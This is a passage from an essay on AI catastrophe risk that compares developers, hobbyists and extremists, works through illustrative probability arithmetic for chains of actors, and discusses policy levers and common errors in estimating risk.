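The phrase "however careful it is" goes too far unless care makes no difference. In the first example, the laboratories have the capability to themselves for four months and run a 0.5% risk in that time. If they were as careless as the other developers, the risk would be 2%. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that no team can make superintelligence safe with today's methods, and that even the more cautious companies are reckless. If they are right, $p$ is close to 100% for whoever builds it first, and ranking developers by care is nearly pointless for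 that danger. The ranking would still be useful for hacking and biological weapons, where existing precautions work at least partly.

One response is to have fewer developers. Merging the three laboratories would lower their combined risk from 1.5% to 0.5% if the new organisation were as careful as each of them was. The merger would reduce risk as long as the new organisation's $p$ stayed below 1.5%. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* says it is very unclear whether centralising development would be good, but its best guess is that it would be harmful overall because it would concentrate power.

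### How actors combine

A catastrophe may involve several of these actors in turn. For example, a developer could publish a capable model's weights, a hobbyist could remove the safeguards, and a criminal or extremist could use the result. The sequence can start earlier if the developer distilled its model from one made by a careful laboratory. In a small example, the maker of the original WormGPT reportedly turned an open-weight model into a chatbot for criminals.

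The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of its links. Suppose that in a given year:

- there is a 30% chance that someone publishes a sufficiently dangerous model
- hobbyists are almost certain to remove its safeguards
- there is a 5% chance that an extremist then makes a serious attempt
- such an attempt has a 10% chance of success

The overall chance is 0.15%. Halving the first, third or fourth figure halves the total. The hobbyists' figure is much harder to reduce. There are about a thousand known producers of uncensored models, and if each has a 1% chance of altering this model, persuading 90% of them to stop would still leave a 63% chance that somebody alters it.

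Restraint by one developer may not achieve much either. If five developers each have a 7% chance of publishing such a model, the chance that at least one does is 30%. If one of the five decides never to publish, that chance falls only to 25%. A rule that covers all five would reduce it far more. One developer's restraint matters more when its open model is well ahead of the others, because waiting then gives defenders time.

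The extremist is the most blameworthy, but the developer and the hobbyist can also be at fault for the same deaths. A developer is reckless if it publishes a model it has good reason to think dangerous, knowing the safeguards will last a few days, unless it can justify the risk. The hobbyist is usually careless.

It is usually best to intervene where there are few actors and they are hard to replace. Early on, that means the leading laboratories and the developers of the strongest open-weight models. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that once a model is on thousands of private computers, nobody can detect its misuse or enforce its guardrails. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise says that controlling what developers build and release becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Attention then has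 to move to the last actors who can prevent harm, the companies that sell synthetic DNA and the operators of vulnerable computer systems.

Trying to stop the spread of dangerous AI permanently would be expensive and intrusive. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, but they took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. An AI model of fixed ability needs fewer chips every year, so governments would have to watch ever more people.

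Chains of actors also complicate the ranking, because an attack like the one above could count against the developer, the hobbyist and the extremist. The rows of the table therefore overlap, and adding them up would count the same risk more than once. It is better to ask, for each kind of actor, how much the total risk would fall if all its members behaved well.

### Common errors

Leaders' statements can be a poor guide to what their organisations do. Musk's warnings, for example, have not made xAI careful. Leaders also adjust their language to their audience. Yudkowsky and Soares quote testimony to Congress in which Amodei compared future AI models to cars and aeroplanes. They call the comparison disingenuous because he puts the risk of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25%.

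Rating only the actors that disclose their failures penalizes them for being honest. Relying on public information also distorts estimates of how many malicious actors there are. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, an estimate based on public incidents would be at least thirty times too low.

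One member of a category can account for most of its risk. If 99 of 100 criminal groups each had a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year and the other had a 2% chance, their combined risk would be about 3%, and that one group would account for two-thirds of it. Anyone who judged the groups by their average risk, 0.03%, would conclude that every group was a minor threat and might spread the police too thinly to stop the dangerous one.

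Careful actors also make mistakes, including about how much risk they are taking. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime Manhattan Project, said he would not go ahead if the chance that an atomic bomb would destroy the Earth was above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. The designers of a later hydrogen bomb did use a wrong model, which treated one form of lithium as almost inert, and the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated.

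A laboratory that estimates its own risk at 0.5% could be wrong in the same way. If there is a 5% chance that its safety methods don't work and the true risk is 20%, its overall risk is about 1.5%, not far below the 2% assumed for the less careful developers.
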